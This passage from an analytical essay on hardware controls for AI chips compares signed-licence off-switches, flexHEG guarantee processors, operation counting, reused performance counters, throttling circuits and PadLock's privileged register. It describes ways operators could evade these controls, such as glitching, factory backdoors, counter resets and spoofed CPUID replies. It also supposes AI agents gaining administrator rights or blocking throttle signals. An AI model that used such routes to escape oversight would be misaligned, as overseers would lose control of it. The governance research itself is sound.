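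Petrie gives the number of blocks an attacker would have to defeat as all of them in the introduction, but as a majority in the description of the design. The true number would depend on how much useful work the chip could do with some blocks halted. Petrie lists such partial operation among the threats and recommends auditing the chip's layout to ensure that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks.

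### Checking the numbers

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. Petrie cites a published design for ECDSA, a widely used signature method, that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is at most 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator adds little, since one published design uses about 70 transistors.

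An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block of 40,000 would be about one two-millionth of the total. 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5%. Petrie gives this as a share of the chip's area, which is a fair approximation only if the blocks are about as densely packed as the rest of the chip.

Ansari considers the budget of 40,000 transistors tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting against side channels (clues, such as power use, that can reveal a secret to an attacker) and detecting deliberate electrical disturbances both take space, power and design effort. The objection about side channels has less force against Petrie's main design, which has no secret to leak. The design must still detect disturbances, because an attacker might use them to try to make a block accept a bad licence. But even if the extra protection tripled the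 size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so the design effort seems a more serious problem than the space.

If a block generated a nonce for which the authoriser had already signed a licence, the owner could reuse that licence. Petrie estimates how many licences might exist after five years by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day, and 5 × 365 days. Petrie gives the total as about 36 trillion, but these factors give 3.65 trillion. Using 10,000 blocks per chip, as the paper does elsewhere, would give about 36 trillion.

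The mistake makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches one from an old licence is negligible either way. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces. The chance of a match is about 1 in 10^26 with 3.65 trillion old licences and about 1 in 10^25, the figure in the paper, with 36 trillion.

These odds assume that the nonces are random. If a security block exposed settings like those of PadLock's random-number generator, the operator might be able to make its nonces less random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that biasing one would not be enough to compromise the nonces.

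The size of the messages also depends on the number of blocks. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes, which is close to that estimate, but 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Either amount is small for a data centre, but Petrie notes that operators of isolated facilities may object to any regular outgoing message, since it might carry stolen data.

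The load on the authoriser would be much heavier. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be about 230,000 a second. The private key would be in constant use, so the authoriser could not keep it in a vault and take it out only occasionally.

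### Whom the design is meant to stop

Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips (10,000 or more), so unlocking a handful in a laboratory would not defeat it. The design must also stop anyone from misusing the blocks to shut down legitimate users, steal data or alter calculations.

The main adversary is a well-funded non-state group, such as a secret project with a billion dollars and experts in chip hardware. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 per chip, so the group might be able to afford an attack that is merely expensive to develop. The design therefore has to make the work slow and costly on every chip. Petrie also describes a more ambitious goal of withstanding a government that possesses the chips and openly tries to unlock them. This government may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses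 in cryptographic methods.

Having many blocks helps most against attacks that someone must carry out block by block, such as physically altering the circuits or glitching them (disturbing the voltage or using a laser to cause an error at a critical moment). Glitches are unreliable even against one circuit, and the attacker would need them to work on thousands. Petrie adds other obstacles, such as varying the timing of checks between blocks and placing the security transistors next to the logic they control, so that any alteration risks breaking the chip.

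Ansari points out that the repeated blocks are spread across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. An enclosure around one supervisory processor is easier to strengthen, but it brings back the single point of failure.

Ten thousand identical copies give no protection against a flaw that they all share. A mistake in the block's logic would be in every block, and so would a backdoor that someone added at the factory. A break in the signature method would also affect all of them at once. Petrie's answer to backdoors is to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. For the rest, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip:

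- One kind replaces the random nonce with the block's own identity and a counter. Each licence uses up one antifuse bit, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits.
- Another replaces public-key signatures, some of which a future quantum computer might break, with a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser. This brings back the risk that someone extracts the secret.
- A third uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the nonce asks for. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know up to half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. That is 2^25, or roughly 34 million, possibilities. At one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year.

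Ansari's analysis suggests that tampering during production deserves more attention than later tampering in a laboratory. Governments have the equipment to edit individual chips, but doing so thousands of times is economically implausible even for them. A backdoor introduced during design, manufacture or packaging would spread through an entire production run. Repetition helps least against this kind of attack, and inspecting samples may be the only defence outsiders can carry out themselves.

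### Keys, outages and faulty blocks

In both designs, whoever holds the private key can turn chips on. A thief with the key could produce unlimited licences that the security blocks would accept as genuine. Losing the key would be just as serious, because the authoriser could never issue another licence and the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions to guard against loss, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The paper also calls for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it.

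Petrie's other safeguard is to divide the power to sign. The 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from some fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds, and the 2025 paper proposes a similar quorum. Because chips are off by default, a rule requiring every member to sign would let any one of them stop everyone's chips by doing nothing. A two-thirds rule would remove that veto, though about a third of the members could still block approval together. Ansari, who reviewed proposals for several governments to approve large training runs jointly, found no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen when a signatory fails to respond.

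*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a licensing arrangement in which the outside party would see the licences but could not withhold them. A treaty partner might find this easier to accept than a veto, though licensing would then serve as a reporting system rather than an off-switch.

A network failure has the same effect as a refusal. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences make the chips more dependable but delay any shutdown the authoriser wants. Because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, a data centre would need new licences for every block after a power cut, even if the old ones had days left.

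Security blocks can also break. Each one controls logic that the chip needs, so a single faulty block could spoil the calculations. If one block in a million were defective and each chip had 10,000 blocks, about 1% of chips would have at least one bad block. Petrie expects chip designers to manage this with the methods they already use for the many other ready-made circuits on a chip.

A security flaw would be harder to fix in the embedded design, because manufacturers can update firmware but cannot rewire a chip they have sold. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. It also says that current AI chips have a poor record on security; for example, most high-performance chips do not appear to be tested by leading outside security experts. Although the firmware design is easier to attack, it is also easier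 to repair, which may be a reason to use it first even if the embedded design is the eventual goal. Petrie planned for a later move to more secure hardware by keeping the licence format and approval process the same.

Building the blocks into new chips would take years and need the support of the leading chip designers. Older chips would keep running even after the first new ones went on sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says that with AI chip controls in general, a significant share of the world's computing capacity would be outside any such system during the transition.

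### From a design to a working circuit

Petrie's 2025 design paper convincingly shows that the mechanism is conceivable and that its parts are of a plausible size. It builds on circuits that other engineers have published, and its estimate of the space required holds up even with a fairly generous allowance for error. But the paper contains conceptual diagrams and no simulation, detailed layout or test chip, so the claim that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks is about a chip that has not yet been built.

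Other published work does not close that gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, but acknowledges that not all mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready to deploy. Ansari's April 2026 review lists embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes.

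Ma and Forzani, writing in mid-2026, object to the design's purpose as well as its maturity. They consider shutting down a whole chip too drastic for most threats, because it would also stop harmless work on the same chip, and propose slowing the chip down in stages instead. They also call whole-chip shutdown a single point of failure, a phrase Petrie uses in a different sense. Thousands of blocks make it hard for an attacker to keep a chip running without permission, but they don't help a legitimate user whose authoriser has stopped responding.

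Their paper contains one sign of further work on the off-switch. They cite a 2026 code repository, *Security Block Architecture*, by Petrie and Peter Drotos, when discussing how long a chip would take to validate a signed command. With code for a security block, other engineers could simulate it and check the estimate of 40,000 transistors. Testing how well the blocks resist a physical attack would require manufactured chips.

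## Designs that supervise, count or slow computation

A signed licence like the one Petrie proposes controls whether a chip may run but doesn't limit what it runs. A company with enough licences could train a model of any size, and the authoriser could respond only by letting the chips stop. Other designs check a chip's software, count the arithmetic it performs or slow it down. Each has settings that somebody must be able to change, such as a limit on operations, so it matters who can write to them, as with PadLock's enable bit.

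### A module that refuses outdated software

The main component of the 2024 architecture from CNAS is a hardened security module in every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, it would also check that the licence is current. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

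This closes a gap in Petrie's firmware design, because an owner who refused a security fix would lose the use of the chip. Updates could also add new rules, and CNAS suggests that governments could use updates to implement changes to export regulations.

The operator can install an update or a licence but cannot create one. The manufacturer or a regulator issues each licence for a single chip. Ansari describes this type of licence as a digitally signed certificate, so the chip can authenticate it much as it would in Petrie's designs.

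The same hardware would support attestation, in which a developer could prove how much computation or which dataset a training run used without handing over the data. CNAS presents this as an alternative to secret monitoring.

AI chips already had some of the necessary parts in 2024, and CNAS thought that leading firms could add the rest in 18 months to four years, with physical security being the hardest part. Ansari cites an estimate from the same work that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the firms had started in January 2024, the chips would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032.

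### FlexHEG: a supervisor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would assign supervision to a separate processor. An early account, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

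Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a design in which a "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows the rules. A sealed enclosure protects both, either by showing evidence of tampering or by disabling the accelerator when it detects an intrusion. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish its plans for outsiders to inspect without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. The guarantee processor could also sign a certificate stating that a workload followed a rule, which the owner could show to a regulator while keeping the model private.

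In the more secure version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. The interlock uses AES to encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 doing this encryption itself would need about 3% of its computing power for traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and about 11% for traffic to its main memory. They therefore prefer a dedicated encryption circuit. This circuit would be part of the control, unlike the AES unit in PadLock, which is the accelerator that the switch turns on and off.

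Outside engineers might find it easiest to put the interlock in the network interface controller (NIC), which connects an accelerator to the wider data-centre network. Data centres can replace the NIC without redesigning the AI chip. But it doesn't handle all the traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 systems, 72 chips exchange data over NVLink, and only data going to the wider network passes through a NIC. The guarantee processor could learn about the rest by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

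Sealing the hardware also makes it harder to cool and repair. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat that has to escape through the enclosure. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in each enclosure so that nobody has to open it after every fault.

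#### What the supervisor checks

A guarantee processor with access only to a stream of matrix multiplications cannot easily determine their purpose. One solution is to keep detailed logs for a human auditor, but that could expose trade secrets. Another is to classify workloads from patterns such as power use and network traffic, but that may produce false alarms and miss disguised workloads.

Petrie and Aarne recommend concentrating ambitious research on a third approach, in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. The declarations together form a graph of how the workload produced each piece of data, and a program can check that graph against the rules.

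If each accelerator added 10 kilobytes a second to the graph, a cluster of 100,000 would add a gigabyte a second. No single guarantee processor could keep a full copy for long, so the processors would have to share the checking or store a summary.

### Changing the rules

A limit that seems sensible today may be too strict or too loose in two years, so flexHEG's rules must be changeable. According to *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), several parties would set and update them through a cryptographically secure mechanism, which would guarantee that only agreed restrictions take effect.

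Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking updates. The guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. When it receives an update, it computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against the list, counting each signer once. It accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* authorised signers have provided valid signatures. With five signers and a threshold of three, for example, neither the operator nor any single government could change the rules alone. Minor adjustments within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement, and an update could change the list of signers.

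Signatures block unauthorised updates but don't make an operator install authorised ones. That doesn't matter if the guarantee processor only produces certificates, because each certificate shows which rules the processor applied. To enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne add a licence that states the oldest firmware version allowed. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the licence has expired or its own firmware is too old. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for operators, especially at sites with no internet connection.

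Buyers may worry that the signers will later impose much harsher rules. To reassure them, the designers could include a reduced-speed fallback mode that no update can remove. But if somebody found a security flaw in that mode, the signers couldn't fix it without the users' cooperation.

The 2024 FlexHEG memo called for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use, which is only one of the functions the full system needs. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that a version built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier development. Ansari lists FlexHEG, along with the embedded off-switch, among mechanisms that still lack working prototypes.

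### Counting operations across many chips

The best-developed example of a flexHEG rule is a limit on the number of operations that go into a model. A developer could try to get round such a limit by describing one large training run as several unrelated ones, or by reporting that most of a data centre was serving customers when all of it was training. Petrie and Aarne propose counting every operation that could have influenced a result, whichever chip performed it:

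1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new identity and starts a log with its own count at zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock raises that count.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every accelerator that could have contributed and how many operations each has done.
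5. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

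This log stays small, unlike the full graph of operations. It needs 16 bytes for an identity and 12 for a count for each accelerator, so a log covering a million accelerators would be about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne round this up to 30 megabytes and consider it small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because it could contain the results of an earlier run. Either an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from, or the system would have to hold it for a long time before use. In the paper's example, the system halts a run at 10^26 operations and holds outside data for three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the delays would total 27 months, plus the time the runs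 took. The rule would considerably slow a developer trying to evade the limit, but it would not make training the larger model impossible.

The whole scheme depends on the count in step 3. Petrie and Aarne assume an interlock can obtain it, perhaps from the accelerator's counters, the code sent to the accelerator or its power use. If the count is wrong, the interlocks will pass the error around the cluster.

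### Reusing the counters already on AI chips

A performance counter is a register that the hardware increments each time a certain event happens, such as an arithmetic operation or a memory access. Programmers use counters to find out why code is slow. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other devices, and measures its own power use. In their 2024 survey, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed adapting these counters for governance, with added logic to hold maximum values set by a licence.

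Of the published designs, this is the most similar to PadLock's switch, since it would repurpose registers that chipmakers included for ordinary engineering reasons. But software writes PadLock's enable bit to change what the hardware does, whereas the hardware updates a counter so that software can read what has happened. To turn a counter into a control, a designer would have to add a limit and a circuit that acts when the count reaches it.

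In RAND's proposal, the licence issuer sets the limit, and the chip could authenticate it by checking a signature. The count is harder to protect, and a signed limit of a billion operations does little to restrict an operator who can reset the counter to zero or change which events it includes.

That is the main reason Ansari considers reused counters the weakest of three metering designs against an adversary, behind flexHEG and Petrie's thousands of security blocks. Chipmakers built the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering, and firmware interfaces give access to them. The ranking is an engineering judgement, not the result of a test on an H100. How easily an operator could falsify the counts would depend on what the firmware allowed. If a chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, the operator can't simply install a version that reports false counts. The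 manufacturer could also remove any command for resetting the counters, though debugging tools may need such commands.

Reusing counters is also the cheapest option, because chips already have them. Ansari recommends it for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and recommends an enclosed guarantee processor for international agreements. The two could also work together. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters among flexHEG's possible data sources and suggest checking them against power measurements, which are difficult to falsify without physical changes.

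### Slowing a chip without stopping it

A chip that reaches its limit could be slowed instead of shut down. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton University published simulations of circuits that would slow an AI chip by restricting its access to data. They modelled an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, in a simulator that follows a GPU's activity cycle by cycle.

The simulated chip ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. During prefill, when the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. During decode, when the model produces its answer one piece at a time, the chip spends more of its time waiting for data.

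The team tested ten kinds of restriction and designed circuits for four. Three of these act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all of the chip's cores share. The fourth acts on "shared memory", a smaller and faster store inside each core. The table shows the results of cutting each resource to one eighth or, for delay, making it eight times as long.

| Restriction | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle (prefill) |
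|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less usable L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not shown |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses at once | 63% | 17% | 0 | About 5,000 |

An 80% loss means the same work takes five times as long. Slowing the chip's internal network caused an even larger loss in prefill, 87%, but the team set that option aside because it would slow almost every kind of work. Three of the chosen restrictions slowed six other GPU programs, from areas such as graphics and scientific computing, much less than they slowed the language models. Limiting shared memory also slowed one of the six substantially.

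No single restriction slows both reading a prompt and writing the answer by 80%. With most of the L2 cache unavailable, a chip would take five times as long to read a prompt but would write the answer at nearly full speed. The controlling party would have to know which phase mattered or apply several restrictions together, and most pairs that the team tested had a smaller combined effect than their separate effects would suggest.

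Flip-flops are circuits that each store one bit. Ma and Forzani estimate that each restriction would take fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops. Two of the designs slightly exceed that, but the added circuitry is still small relative to the whole chip. All four designs together would add 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 40 transistors per flip-flop, that is about a million transistors, on a type of chip that has tens of billions.

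The restrictions also act quickly. Each circuit changes its setting in one cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. Reducing the usable cache is slowest because data already in the blocked part remains available until other data replaces it. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second they take about 57 microseconds. The settling times cover only prefill. In decode, the added delays build up towards the end of the calculation, so the team's measure of speed didn't show them properly.

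All of these results are for running finished models. The team didn't simulate training, which many proposed rules are meant to limit. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI model could gain little by rewriting its code to suit a restricted chip, because the code they used already adapts to the hardware. However, they didn't test deliberate rewrites. An operator with five times as many chips might also recover the lost output, unless those chips were restricted too.

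#### Who could operate the throttle

Unlike a disabled PadLock unit, a throttled AI chip would still produce correct answers, only later, so programs wouldn't need a flag to keep working. Ma and Forzani rely on this when they assume that the throttles have no software-visible interface. Their cache restriction resembles Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, which reserves parts of a processor's cache for particular programs, but privileged software controls Intel's version through MSRs.

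The team imagines an adversary who may be an AI model with broad control of the host computer, a person with physical access to the chip, or both. It assumes that neither can alter the chip's hardware, so the simulations test how much the throttles would slow a model and how much overhead they would add, but not whether they would withstand tampering.

Ma and Forzani suggest that either a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour or a command from a trusted authority could set the throttle. The detector would depend on advances in understanding how models work. The chip would have to validate the authority's command cryptographically, and they cite Petrie's security blocks as an example of how to do this. They don't decide who the authority should be, and their count of flip-flops doesn't include the circuit for checking its commands.

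The throttle command could also fail to arrive. The simulated chip runs at full speed until something triggers the throttle, and Ma and Forzani acknowledge that an AI model or a person might try to block the signal. Petrie's licences avoid this problem by making the chip stop when it no longer receives messages. The same approach can slow a chip instead of stopping it. In one RAND licensing scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

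## Whom a switch can bind

Licensing, guarantee processors and signed limits all keep the operator from setting the control alone. They also add circuitry, delays and keys that somebody has to guard. A register like PadLock's needs none of this, so a designer needs a good reason to give up its simplicity. The reason is a short argument:

1. A control binds a party only if that party cannot set it.
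2. The operator can write to PadLock's register.
3. So PadLock's register does not bind the operator.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need some qualification.

### Testing the premises

Rules often bind people who are able to break them. Most drivers could exceed the speed limit, but many obey it because they fear a fine. The fine works only if the police can find out how fast the car was going. The first premise, however, is about what a switch achieves without outside penalties.

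The premise also needs a time limit, because people can bind themselves by choosing a setting now that they can't change later, as when firmware sets a lock bit or a manufacturer blows a fuse. A setting therefore binds a party only if that party can't undo it while the control is supposed to apply. PadLock's documented interface doesn't let operators bind themselves this way, because an operator who clears the enable bit can set it again immediately.

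Even a party who can't touch the switch may be able to get around it. A program without access to PadLock's AES unit can still encrypt in software, though more slowly. The first premise therefore gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for binding someone. Whether a party can change the switch also usually depends on its money and time, since an attacker with enough of both can alter almost any chip.

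The second premise is well supported, since VIA Technologies documented the enable bit for privileged programs to use. An operator can even undo a restriction without knowing about it, because the start-up code that kernel developer Garzik wrote for Linux turns a disabled unit back on.

The premise would fail on a machine whose owner had no access to privilege level 0. A manufacturer could build a computer around a VIA processor and make it start only kernels that the manufacturer had signed, much as phone makers do. The owner could not install a kernel that changed the register. But the signature check would be what bound the owner, and the register would only switch the accelerator on or off as the manufacturer had decided. Petrie's firmware design depends on the same principle.

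A privileged register restricts people whose software runs above the layer that writes to it. A kernel can use it to restrict applications, and a hypervisor can use it to restrict a guest kernel. It doesn't restrict whoever controls the lowest layer, because no layer beneath theirs can switch the accelerator off.

### From an ordinary program to a state

The switch in VIA's PadLock can bind an ordinary program, which can neither use the AES unit nor turn it back on once the kernel has turned it off. The restriction is crude, however, because the switch has no separate setting for each program. To deny the unit to only one program, the kernel would have to change the register every time it switched to or from that program. A program run with administrator rights could also escape the restriction by using Linux's MSR module to write to the register.

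The switch can also bind a cloud tenant in a virtual machine. The Linux kernel document *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation* includes a command that the host uses to write the virtual machine's MSRs. The provider keeps control of the physical register, so it could turn off PadLock's AES unit for every tenant on a processor, and none of them could turn it back on. Renting a whole server without a hypervisor is different, because the tenant's kernel would run directly on the hardware.

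A cooperative cloud provider has simpler ways to control the use of AI chips than a switch. Ansari notes that providers can already suspend accounts or limit how many accelerators a customer gets, and often do. But customers can move to a provider in another country or divide their work among several. Ansari cites a RAND calculation for BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. A switch on one provider's machines would not limit a customer's total computation across providers.

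The register does not bind the machine's administrator, who can change the kernel, install a different one or restart the machine, which normally turns the units back on. A company can restrain an individual employee by dividing these powers so that no one person has all of them. But the company as a whole still has them, and export rules and treaties mostly govern what companies and states do.

An owner with physical possession can do everything an administrator can, and can also replace the firmware chip or the motherboard and work on the processor for months in private. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this threat is unusual, because much work on chip security has aimed to protect users from people who want their secrets. Here the users may be the attackers. Designers can reuse existing security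 components, but O'Gara and colleagues want them tested again, because they were designed for other threats and a successful attack could now do more harm.

PadLock belongs to the older tradition, since VIA had no reason to distrust the machine's owner.

A state has still more options, because it can order any company in its territory to write to a register and may employ people who design chips. It can also order companies to keep a feature turned off, and many would obey. The law would then bind them, and they would use the register to comply.

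### When the constrained party is an AI model

An AI model has no fixed place among these parties, because its privileges depend on what the operator allows. Ma and Forzani argue that ordinary access control assumes that an accountable person started each program. If the system trusts the person, it trusts the program. But a model may not do what that person wanted, even if the person is honest.

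The problem is worse for agents, which are models that act on a computer by using its tools. Ma and Forzani describe a dilemma in which an agent needs broad access to be useful but could misuse it. Agents such as Claude Code can run commands, start other programs and modify files on the host. A privileged register can bind an agent that runs as an ordinary program, but not one with administrator rights. The operator might grant those rights so that the agent can maintain servers, or the agent might gain them through a software flaw.

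When the switch is meant to restrain an AI agent, the operator usually wants it to work. A switch that the operator controls may then be suitable, provided that the agent can't reach it. The operator could run the agent in a virtual machine and keep the switch in the hypervisor, or control it from a separate computer. Ma and Forzani's throttles go further and have no interface visible to software on the host, so even an agent with full control of the host could not change them directly.

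A licence may be less useful against a misbehaving model than against a smuggler. Ma and Forzani observe that most proposed hardware controls target people who should not have the chip. A misbehaving model might be running on licensed chips owned by a legitimate company. If licences last for days, those chips could keep working for days after the authoriser learned of the problem, whereas the operator could turn off the power at once.

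### The register beside a licensed off-switch

The table compares PadLock's register with the main version of the embedded off-switch from Petrie.

| | PadLock's register | Licensed off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change it | Any code at privilege level 0 | The authoriser adds to the allowance; using the chip reduces it |
| Proof of authority | The privilege level of the running code | A signature that matches a public key in the chip's wiring |
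| Default state | On | Off |
| State after a reset | On again, though the units also need SSE support | Powering on sets the allowance to zero, so the chip needs new licences |
| Protection against reuse of old approvals | None, since the same write works every time | Each licence is valid for one nonce only |
| How the state is reported | Unsigned CPUID flags | No signed report in the main design |

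The last row shows a drawback of Petrie's choice to store no secrets in the main type of security block. The block can check the authoriser's signature with a public key, but it has no private key, so it cannot sign anything itself. An authoriser who receives a nonce would need other evidence of which chip produced it. If a company had both registered and smuggled chips, for example, the authoriser could not tell them apart from the nonces alone.

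Attestation could supply that evidence, but the chip would need a private key that its owner could not read. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of location checks, in which a chip signs its replies to servers in known places and the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. If the owner copied the key to a second chip, that chip could answer from an approved location while the first was somewhere else. So a control that reports on a chip depends on keeping a secret from the chip's owner, while one that only checks licences does not.

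### Why a CPUID answer is weak evidence

Suppose an export agency asks the owner of a Nehemiah processor to show that its AES unit is off. The owner runs CPUID and sends back 0x4C, the value for a unit that is present but disabled. This reply proves very little. It has no signature, so the owner could have made it up. It has no nonce, so it could be a year old, and nothing connects it to a particular processor.

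The agency could write its own program to run CPUID on the owner's machine, but the machine might be virtual. In the KVM source code that Android KVM publishes, KVM answers a virtual machine's CPUID request from a table for that machine, which software on the host fills in. The flags that KVM supports include a "present" and an "enabled" flag for each of PadLock's five units, so a host could return 0x4C while the physical AES unit was on.

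Hosts may change CPUID answers for ordinary reasons, such as letting a virtual machine run on several kinds of processor or hiding details that its user doesn't need. KVM's code returns zeros in place of the processor's serial number, which is the kind of information an export agency might want. The Linux kernel documentation warns that changing the answers after a virtual machine has started may make it unstable. It treats this as a compatibility problem, since the host is entitled to choose the answers.

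A dishonest owner may not need a hypervisor. The KVM code also supports a processor feature that makes CPUID raise an exception when an application runs it. The kernel can then handle the exception and supply its own answer.

Attestation's signature and nonce address these weaknesses only if the protected hardware reads the physical switch itself. If a security processor got PadLock's flags from the owner's kernel, it would validly sign a number that the owner could have chosen.

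### Letting the operator keep the switch

Perhaps the operator can keep control of the switch if protected hardware can reliably report its position. An AI chip could have an enable bit much like PadLock's and a security processor that reads the bit and signs a report of its value. If the report showed the wrong value, an outsider could impose a penalty.

This is the best reply to the argument against PadLock's register. A fault in the reporting hardware would not have to stop the chip, and a foreign government would not have the power to shut down someone else's data centre. Ansari compares controls on AI chips with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities with the states' consent and has no power to disable them remotely.

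The reply doesn't refute the argument, because it replaces prevention with detection. The operator can still turn the unit on, and only the expected penalty discourages this. The outsider also has to know what happened between reports. Since one instruction can change PadLock's enable bit, an operator could set it to the approved value whenever a report was due. A useful report would have to include a record of changes, or of total use, that the operator could not erase.

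Petrie suggests, as future work, a tamper-resistant log in which the security blocks attest to the computations they have allowed. Attestation has only a supporting role in the earlier firmware design.

#### When detection is enough

Detection deters only a party that minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification of three situations from CNAS's 2024 work. In the "minimally adversarial" situation, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In the "covertly adversarial" one, they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In the "openly adversarial" one, they spend a great deal and don't care who knows. Signed reports may be enough in the first two situations, but in the third, outsiders mostly learn from them about something the attacker has stopped hiding.

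Someone must also be able to respond to violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. A control that only detects violations leaves more of the enforcement to the institution. That may be acceptable with a large cloud company, which has customers, contracts and future chip purchases to lose, but a smuggler behind a shell company has much less at stake.

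The response also has to come in time. Training a large model can take weeks or months, so a weekly report could reveal a forbidden run while it was still going on. But copying a finished model or using it for a single harmful task might take only hours, and a penalty afterwards would not undo the damage.

Outsiders also need a rule for missing or unclear reports. In the location checks, an owner can make a chip's position less certain by delaying its replies. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements can't rule that out. Petrie's off-switch applies a similar rule automatically, by stopping the chip when no licence arrives. A regulator has to enforce the rule by finding and penalising the owner, which is difficult if nobody knows who the owner is.

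Detection doesn't have to cover every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* describes agreements built around a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, an inspector could lose track of a few hundred without much danger, unless whoever had them also had thousands of other missing chips.

The risk of false alarms is a reason to prefer detection to automatic shutdown. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could be troublesome in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would average ten a day. Reporting these alarms would lead to ten enquiries a day, whereas shutting chips down automatically could interrupt a cluster-wide training run ten times a day.

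### Three tiers of adversary

How secure a control needs to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers and objects to treating "tamper-proof" as something a chip either is or isn't.

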